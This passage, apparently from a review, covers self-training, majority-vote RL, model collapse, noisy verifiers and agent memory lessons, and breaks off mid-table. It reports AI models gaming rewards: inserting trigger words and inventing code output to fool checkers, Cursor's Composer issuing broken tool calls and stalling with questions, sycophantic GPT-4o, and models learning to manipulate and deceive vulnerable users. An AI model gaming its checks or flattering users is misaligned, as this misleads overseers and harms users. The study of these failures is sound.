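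It also looked for facts in four ways: from phrases in running text, from lists and tables, from the form of names, and from rules that infer one fact from others. NELL accepted a fact if one method was more than 90% confident or if several methods proposed it. If c phrases supported a fact, its confidence was

1 − 0.5^c

which is 50% for one phrase and 94% for four. This is correct if each phrase is wrong half the time and the phrases err independently. Phrases learned from the same false belief don't err independently, so four of them may be worth little more than one.

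Judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. With samples of this size, each figure is uncertain by up to 10 points, but the overall decline is too large to be sampling error. The constraints at best slowed the decline, and Carlson and colleagues did not run NELL without them to compare. This version of NELL never withdrew a belief, so a false one kept producing bad examples and could block the correct one through the exclusion rules. NELL may also have learned the most easily recognised facts first, which would explain part of the decline.

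The designers planned for a person to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day correcting NELL. In the first run, people did little more than screen the inference rules, which took a few minutes after every tenth round. Mitchell later reported that NELL's reading accuracy improved between January 2010 and November 2014, when people gave an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback per category or relation each month. That is very little correction for a program with millions of beliefs. NELL's methods also changed over those years, so the improvement can't all be due to the feedback.

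### Rewarding the majority answer

A language model can answer the same question many times, and its answers can then be compared. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to mathematics problems as follows:

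1. Take a problem without its answer and have the model write 64 solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Count the final answers. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions. Those that reach the pseudo-label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
4. Adjust the model so that solutions with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.
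5. Continue with other problems and return to this one in a later pass, when the changed model votes again.

Suppose that a problem has only two plausible answers and that each solution is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of the 64 solutions are right is

C(64, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(64 − k)

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from 64. Adding this up for every k above 32, plus half of it for a tie at 32, gives the chance that the pseudo-label is right.

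| Solutions | Pseudo-label right if p = 0.6 | Pseudo-label right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 16 | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| 64 | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An answer with a modest lead among the system's own answers is almost certain to win a majority vote, whether or not it is correct. Training on the winning answer then widens its lead. If the system's probability of answering a problem correctly starts at 0.6, it will usually move towards 1, and if it starts at 0.4, towards 0.

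Training fails on the second problem only because all the wrong solutions give the same answer. If they were spread evenly over six answers, the right answer would win almost every vote with the same 40% of solutions, and training could raise its share to nearly 100%.

A wrong majority is hard to undo. If the right answer has fallen to 3%, it appears about twice in 64 solutions, and training makes it rarer still. Once all the solutions agree, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the problem no longer changes the model. Only training on other problems could then bring the right answer back.

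### Better on average, worse on many problems

Lin and colleagues tracked how three small models did on each problem in two sets of mathematics problems during training. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems throughout training. They learned to solve another 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. Average accuracy still rose, mainly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

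The comparison between 0.7% and 21.6% is lopsided. A problem counted as learned only if accuracy on it rose from below 15% to at least 50%. It counted as degraded if accuracy began at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 points. A problem whose accuracy rose from 20% to 90% counted as "marginal stable", although majority voting is best at making such problems reliable. The starting accuracy was also an average over the first three checkpoints, so early gains could count as ability the model already had.

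The harm also depended heavily on the model. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points although hardly any problem counted as learned, so the definition of "learned" leaves out much of the improvement. The model was also at little risk of forgetting, because it reliably solved 74.4% of the problems at the start. Damage was worst when a model could solve many of the problems but not reliably. The Llama model had little to forget on AIME 2025, a much harder contest, because it could solve almost none of the problems.

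The Llama row probably combines results from two points in training. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, so it can't have ended above 37%. Even if the other categories contributed as much as they could, overall accuracy would have ended at about 31%, so the 52.1% most likely comes from an earlier checkpoint. If so, overall accuracy had also fallen by the end, and a developer who kept testing the model on problems with known answers would have noticed.

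Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, not the Wang and colleagues who studied wrong advice) saw less damage to the same model in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on MATH-500 and reported only final checkpoints. Ordinary majority voting raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 57.4%, and the trained model still solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority votes had got right. That 90% is not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' 53.8%, because the two groups used different measures and different versions of the training. Lin and colleagues also used smaller batches and updated the model more often, which may have made their run less stable. Their figure is better evidence that training can damage a weak model this much than that it usually does.

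Separate evidence indicates that the method narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC, a set of easier contest problems. Its accuracy per attempt rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The model had become more consistent but had lost many right answers that it used to find occasionally.

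### The flip rate as a warning

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still count how often a pseudo-label changes. Lin and colleagues define a problem's flip rate as the share of its last five votes that produced a different label from the vote before. If six successive votes give 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the label changes in three of the last five votes, so the flip rate is 0.6.

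A high flip rate means no answer dominates yet, and a fall means one now does. In the Llama run on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of the solutions while the flip rate was high and only 3.3% after the rate collapsed. Lin and colleagues call the period before the collapse the extinction window, because it is the last time the right answer is common enough to become dominant. The flip rate fell before accuracy did, so it can give early warning of a drop in accuracy.

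A falling flip rate can mean that the system has settled on either the right answer or a wrong one. If a wrong answer dominates from the start, the rate stays low throughout. A sudden fall is a good reason to stop and check a sample of the new labels by hand.

Lin and colleagues built three safeguards on the flip rate:

- While a label keeps changing, its reward is smaller. At a flip rate of 0.6, the reward is multiplied by 0.7.
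- If the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the solutions gets a small reward, which keeps it in the competition for longer.
- Once a disputed problem has settled on a strong majority, training skips it 70% of the time, up to a quarter of the problems in any one step.

With the safeguards, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the Llama model declined markedly was 28.0%, down from 60.2%. Both figures include smaller declines that the 53.8% above leaves out. The share it solved reliably throughout rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. Its score rose from 52.1% to 57.3%, although a rival method that weights votes by confidence reached 61.7%. The two Qwen models already had high scores on MATH-500 and gained between one and two points. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest relative gain, from 15.6% to 24.1% on AIME 2025, but that contest has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts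 to between two and three problems.

The safeguards also work without access to the right answers. The small reward goes to popular wrong answers as well as right ones, and training also skips problems whose answers have settled correctly. Lin and colleagues found that the best settings differ between data sets. Tuning them therefore requires some problems with known answers, which a developer could also use to check the labels directly.

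### More votes

Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a pseudo-label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may fail to show which answer is the most probable. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the winner of the vote differs from the model's most probable answer. For a problem with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong label is

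B + (1 − 2B) × V

With 64 votes in the earlier example, V is 5.4%, so the label is wrong 5.4% of the time when p is 0.6 and 94.6% of the time when p is 0.4. More votes reduce V but not B, so with enough votes the noise rate of the pseudo-labels approaches the share of problems on which the model prefers a wrong answer. In general, the votes alone are not enough to determine that share.

In one run, a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025 with pseudo-labels that were almost all wrong from the start. Agreement among its solutions rose towards 100% as its accuracy fell to zero. A developer using agreement to measure quality would have wrongly concluded that the model was steadily improving.

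Their own method changes the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It also stores the solutions to a problem once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote gives a different answer. Storing solutions raised the Llama model's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, though it would also preserve a wrong answer that all the solutions agreed on. The method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Training collapsed in two of the 30 with it, compared with three for ordinary voting and 11 for a method that rewards the model's confidence without any vote.

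### Abstaining when agreement is weak

If 64 solutions give many different answers, the winner may have only a handful of votes. The usual training step makes this worse, as Yan and colleagues point out, because it divides rewards by how much they vary within the group. If a share f of the solutions match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a push of

√((1 − f)/f)

Each agreeing solution's push on the model is 0.33 when 90% of the solutions agree and 3 when only 10% do. The total push, which is this value times the number of agreeing solutions, is the same in both cases, so a winning answer with 10% of the votes changes the model about as strongly as one with 90%.

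Yan and colleagues therefore accept a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. Otherwise, no answer gets a reward. The model can still learn what to avoid, because answers with less than 12.5% of the votes get a penalty if the model was also unusually uncertain while writing them. When a model is uncertain, a wrong answer is much easier to identify than the right one, and these negative labels were almost always correct in the run that Yan and colleagues checked.

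With 32 solutions per problem, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 2.6% with ordinary voting to 8.4%. Accuracy was 3.9% without the thresholds and 1.2% without the penalties. On the easier AMC problems, removing the thresholds made no real difference.

Abstaining too often also hurts performance. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the same model scored 29.5% with abstaining, slightly below its 31.6% with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues think that it had too little knowledge of physics for its answers to agree often. It also wrote the same correct answer in different forms or with different rounding, which split the vote. The thresholds then rejected so many labels that little was left to learn from. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, abstaining gave 41.6% on Minerva, while ordinary voting peaked at 14.5% before the model deteriorated.

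The thresholds protect against scattered answers, but if 60% of the solutions agree on a wrong answer and 40% on the right one, the wrong answer passes both tests.

### Checking answers with tools

Correcting a wrong majority requires information that the votes don't contain. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) get this information by running programs. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's answer. If the two match, the solution counts as several votes, five in the most successful setting.

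Suppose that 40 of 64 solutions are wrong and all give the same answer, while 24 are right. Each solution that passes the check gets five votes, and each of the others gets one. If 12 of the right solutions and 4 of the wrong ones pass, the right answer gets 12 × 5 + 12 = 72 votes and the wrong one gets 4 × 5 + 36 = 56. The right answer wins, though it would have lost an unweighted vote and half of the right solutions failed the check.

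This method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of problems. Most of the gains were between one and five points, and some were smaller than the usual difference between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all 15. The check changed the winning answer on 5% to 13% of problems. The second model correctly judged only three-quarters of the solutions it checked, so Liao and colleagues give passing solutions extra votes instead of discarding the rest, which worked less well.

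How the tool was used mattered too. When Liao and colleagues let the model being trained run programs while solving problems, and then took the usual vote, it did worse than with no tool because faulty programs added their own mistakes to the vote.

The clearest case came from logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The untrained model solved 52.1% of them. Majority voting reduced this to 48.6%, while votes weighted by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. A solver can check answers to these puzzles exactly, but most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked that way.

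### Repeated training on generated text

A model's answers can also become training data indirectly. People publish text that chatbots have written, crawlers collect it, and developers train the next model on it.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the danger widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, so the loss rose by about 0.34. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

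Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain fact, and each model generates the 1,000 documents used to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact, because it is no longer in the data.

In the same experiments, performance declined only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original articles into each generation's data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that replacing old data with generated data is unrealistic, since old web pages mostly remain available. When they trained language models on children's stories and added each generation's output to all the earlier data, the loss stopped rising from one generation to the next. It kept rising when they replaced the data each time.

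A simple average shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates a mean from n values with a standard deviation of 1, then produces n new values around its estimate. If the next generation sees only the new values, every round adds a random error with a variance of 1/n. After t rounds, the variance of the total error is t/n. If the next generation sees all the values so far, the newest batch is only a fraction 1/t of the data, so its random error counts for 1/t as much. The total variance is then

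(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.645/n. With n = 100, the typical error after 100 rounds is 1.0 if the data are replaced and less than 0.13 if they accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression.

This covers only random errors. Suppose instead that every model shifts its output by the same amount b, as a model with a fixed bias would. After 100 rounds, the estimate is off by 99b if the data are replaced. If they accumulate, it is off by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b, and this sum has no upper limit. Real data then make up only 1% of the pile. If a developer instead keeps them at a fixed share r of every generation's data, the error never exceeds

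b × (1 − r)/r

which is 9b when a tenth of the data are real and b when half are. Old data must therefore keep their weight in the mixture to hold back a consistent error.

Later work is consistent with this. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size, as a developer with a limited budget would. The loss rose slowly, without the runaway increase that occurs when each generation's data replace all the earlier data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses "collapse" for a milder problem, in which adding data stops improving a model. Its theory predicts this even when only 1% of the data are synthetic, if that share stays constant. Similarly, a constant share of errors keeps an estimated average wrong no matter how large the sample grows.

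Generated text can still be useful for pretraining despite these two results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When the supply of data was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. That agrees with the gains from rewriting rejected pages in *Recycling the Web*. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, but it showed no sign of collapse. Mixtures that included textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model did show some of the predicted signs. Such passages can contain only what the model already had, whereas a rephrased page also keeps information from its original author. These experiments covered only one round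 of generation, so they can't show how errors build up when each new model learns from the last.

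## Learning on the job from imperfect feedback

A system that trains only on its own answers can't detect its own consistent mistakes. Outside feedback, such as test results or users' reactions, can correct them, but that feedback also contains errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the system can learn to trigger do more damage.

### When right answers win

When a model writes several programs for the same task and a test suite passes or fails each one, reinforcement learning can use the results in the same way as majority votes. The group-normalised version subtracts the group's average score from each program's score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that program.

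Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error this process tolerates. Their answer depends on a number called Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If tests pass 90% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

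Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The effect of training on p follows in four steps:

1. The share of all answers that pass is q = (1 − false negative rate) − J × p. In the example, if half the programs are wrong, q is 0.6.
2. A right program scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the difference is J. Subtracting the group's average from both leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), makes it J/σ. Here that is 0.6/0.49, or 1.22.
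3. Each training step lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears because a step teaches most when the group contains plenty of both kinds of answer.
4. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, the result is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

As long as the model gives some right and some wrong answers, everything after the minus sign is positive, except possibly J. So the share of wrong answers shrinks if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and grows if J is negative. When J is positive, noise changes how fast the model improves but not the final result.

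Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This is about right early in training but too low later. In the example with a J of 0.6, the equation shows that reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 1.7 times as much training as with a perfect verifier. Reaching 1% takes 3 times as much, and reaching 0.01% takes 25 times as much. The ratio grows because the tests keep rejecting a tenth of the right programs even as wrong programs become rare.

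The equation also assumes large groups, small steps and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often add such a penalty to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, p settles at a level that depends on J, so noise also affects the final value of p.

### The programming experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping some of the test verdicts. They measured how many of 594 other problems it solved at the first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

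| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. All of the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up.

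The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but by those formulas the verifier with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The main equation explains the difference better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the verifier with no false positives passes only about 4% of them all, so σ is small and the push is stronger than the other verifier's. It is more than twice as strong in very large groups and about a quarter stronger in groups of eight, the size used here. If the model were right 87% of the time, the other verifier would have the advantage.

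### A wrong answer that always passes

In the theory, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that 5% of the model's programs use a trick that always passes, such as exiting before the tests can fail. Another 45% contain ordinary mistakes and pass 22% of the time. The false positive rate is still 30% and J is still 0.6.

| | Right | Trick | Ordinary mistakes | All programs that pass | J |
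|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5% | 45% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Most mistakes gone | 90% | 5% | 5% | 87% | 0.29 |
| All mistakes gone | 90% | 10% | 0% | 91% | −0.1 |

Right programs pass 90% of the time and the trick passes 100%, so the trick scores higher in every row. In the first two rows, right programs still score above the group's average and J is positive, but only because the ordinary mistakes fail so often. In the last row, right programs score below the average, and training makes them rarer.

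In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that errors are uniform, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with a correct verifier and with several faulty ones. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

Consistent false negatives also only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic. Such errors do more harm when the model can't avoid them. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in some field, the model learns nothing about that field from it.

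Consistent false positives were worse. One verifier passed any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model's final accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound calculations, but when the word was "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

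Right answers always passed in this experiment, so answers with the trigger could at best match their score. According to Rad and colleagues' fuller theory, when several kinds of answer score equally well, the one that was most common at the start prevails. This fits Egashira and colleagues' results with other trigger phrases. Among phrases that tended to come with wrong answers, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while rare ones mostly died out.

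A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. When a verifier passed answers within some distance of the right one, above or below, the model's accuracy leveled off early. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that only errors on one side passed. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to err consistently in the direction the verifier accepted.

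Using a correct verifier at every tenth step largely fixed the early levelling-off, but preventing the collapse required a correct verdict at every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Consistent errors in real verifiers

Language models that act as judges can make the same kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept stock phrases for opening an argument. A model trained against it came to output just "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

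Consistent false positives don't always have this effect. A weak test suite, for example, passes the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and trained another copy with about a hundred different tests per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the copy trained with the larger test suite was only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

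The share of wrong programs that passed the tests didn't grow over 400 training steps, or in a follow-up twice as long. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang's audit found that about half of the programs that only the original tests accepted were truly wrong, so many of these passes were real test errors.

The effect is probably small because the mistakes have little in common. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that works on many tasks.

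### Reading a table of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, based mostly on experiments with random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and scored it by the average share of tests its programs passed, with −0.25 for a response that contained no code block. The untrained model scored 0.487. When trained with correct verdicts, it peaked at 0.900.

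The table shows the best score during training for 25 combinations of error rates.

| False negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

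In the bottom right corner of the table, J is zero and the model should learn nothing from the verdicts, yet it scores 0.781, far above 0.487. This is because Plesner and colleagues never corrupted the penalty for a missing code block. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, so it could gain a lot just by learning to produce code. The table also reports each run's best score. In a separate set of four runs with half the verdicts flipped, the best scores averaged 0.599, but scores late in training averaged only 0.355, below the untrained model's score.

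Comparing the top right of the table with the bottom left can't show which kind of error is worse, because of how the experiment created the errors. For each group of programs, it randomly decided whether to turn all passes into fails, with a probability equal to the false negative rate, and whether to turn all fails into passes, with a probability equal to the false positive rate. If neither change happens, the system learns the right lesson from the group, and if both happen, it learns the reverse. If only one happens, every program in the group gets the same result, so there is nothing to compare.

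When one rate is 5% and the other is 50%, the lesson is right 47.5% of the time, reversed 2.5% of the time and absent the other 50%. Swapping the two rates doesn't change these figures, and the uncorrupted penalty makes almost no difference to this symmetry. Differences between cells with swapped rates are therefore due to chance. They are as large as 0.026, so other differences of that size in the table mean little, especially since nearly every cell comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritize precision (the share of passed answers that are right), but Plesner and colleagues say they can't establish such a general preference.

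Their better evidence comes from repeated runs that flipped either all the verdicts in a group or none of them. The score, averaged over two late measurements, was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The loss at 20% is uncertain because its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping whole groups is also mild noise, because each group's ranking stays intact or is fully reversed. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of programs' results individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped 10% of groups. Other models may tolerate less noise. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

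Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers. Each judge was used in only one run, but the second run looks much more like learning to exploit a faulty judge's errors than like the effect of random noise. The title's claim therefore holds for random errors that change each time the model attempts a problem, but can't be assumed for a verifier that keeps making the same errors.

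### Repairing the verdicts

The best repair depends on the kind of error. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

One remedy for the rule-based checker's mistakes is to use a small model to recheck only the answers the checker rejects. This method raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

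If a developer knows the error rates, a correction to the training updates can offset random errors. But one such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model.

A judge that wrongly accepts certain phrases needs training to reject them. In one experiment, none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred after this training. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so the judge needs further checks as the model changes. A J measured once may also go out of date. One checker's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as it judged answers from stronger models.

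### Users as the verifier

Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer they like even if it is wrong. Suppose that on ordinary questions, they approve of 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so J, the difference, is 0.4. When they describe a reckless plan and hope for encouragement, they approve of 30% of honest answers and 90% of flattering ones, so J is −0.6. If one conversation in ten is about a reckless plan, the average J is 0.3. But training compares answers to the same request, so it would improve answers to ordinary questions and make answers about reckless plans more flattering.

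OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

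The checks before release missed the problem. Automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

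OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

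Feedback from a small group of users can be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes training models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings, and the problem remained even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Such a small group would have little effect on an average over all users, but the model can learn a separate behaviour for them if something in the conversation identifies them, much as it can learn a separate response to a planted trigger.

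### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models on what users do. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on which suggestions people accept or reject.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, carries out longer tasks. Cursor can collect users' reactions, retrain the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In a comparison with live users, edits by an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Individual reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress.

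Large batches average out random errors but not loopholes, and Composer found two. One was to issue deliberately broken tool calls (requests to programs such as a file editor) on hard tasks. AI Beat (2026) explains that Cursor had originally filtered malformed outputs out of the training data, so they never received a bad score. Suppose a model gets +1 for an edit that the user keeps and −1 for one that the user rejects, and expects to succeed at a hard task 30% of the time. Trying then scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call is filtered out and brings no penalty. The filter was meant to clean the data, but it created a consistent error in the feedback.

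Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, so it edited code less often. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor closed the first loophole by counting invalid calls as bad examples, and the second by changing the reward for clarifying questions.

Cursor argues that live training gives a model more loopholes to exploit but also makes cheating harder to get away with. This is plausible for a missing edit, which a programmer will probably notice and dislike. User feedback is a weaker defence against flattery, since the people who tried the new GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it.

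## Learning on the job through stored experience

An agent whose model stays fixed can still learn from its work by writing notes after a task and retrieving them for later tasks. Some notes are records of what the agent did, what it observed and how the task ended. Others are lessons: rules, summaries or procedures that a model inferred from the records.

### How a chance failure becomes a rule

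Suppose an agent exports data every night with one of two tools. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B 60%. One night A fails by chance.

1. A model reads the record of that night and writes a lesson: start with tool B.
2. The next night, the agent searches its memory for notes on exports and finds the lesson.
3. It uses B, which happens to work.
4. The model reads the new record, sees a success and writes another lesson in favour of B.

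The memory now holds two lessons favoring B from two different nights. They look like independent evidence, although one led to the other. The agent has also stopped using A, so it no longer collects records that could correct the mistake, and a random error has become a consistent one.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how a lesson written from a chance failure affects the next choice of tool. It tested 11 language models on 256 invented tool-choice situations. Before choosing, each model saw a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, the result of the last run, and one note. When the better tool had just failed by chance and the note was the lesson written from that failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note and the same log, they did so 0.4% of the time.

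Most of the effect came from situations where the log included no statement that failures were independent, so an agent could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was broken. Six of the models showed a clear effect and five showed little or none. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on average, so there is less evidence for the last step of the example, at least when the agent can also see the full log.

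*Hippo* (2026) describes a case in which one poor lesson made an agent fail several tasks. The agent had to list the GitLab repositories to which a user had contributed and which had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and its lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The advice was sound but gave no method for checking the stars. The agent then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks and returned "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, though suitable repositories existed. A later version of the system produced a lesson on how to sort the repositories and verify the star counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The later version differed in two ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

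### Evidence that stored experience helps

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and a program checked whether the agent had left the bank's database in the right state. Each task came up four times. In one version, the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a rule for later use. The table gives the results for Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights.

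| Feedback after each attempt | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
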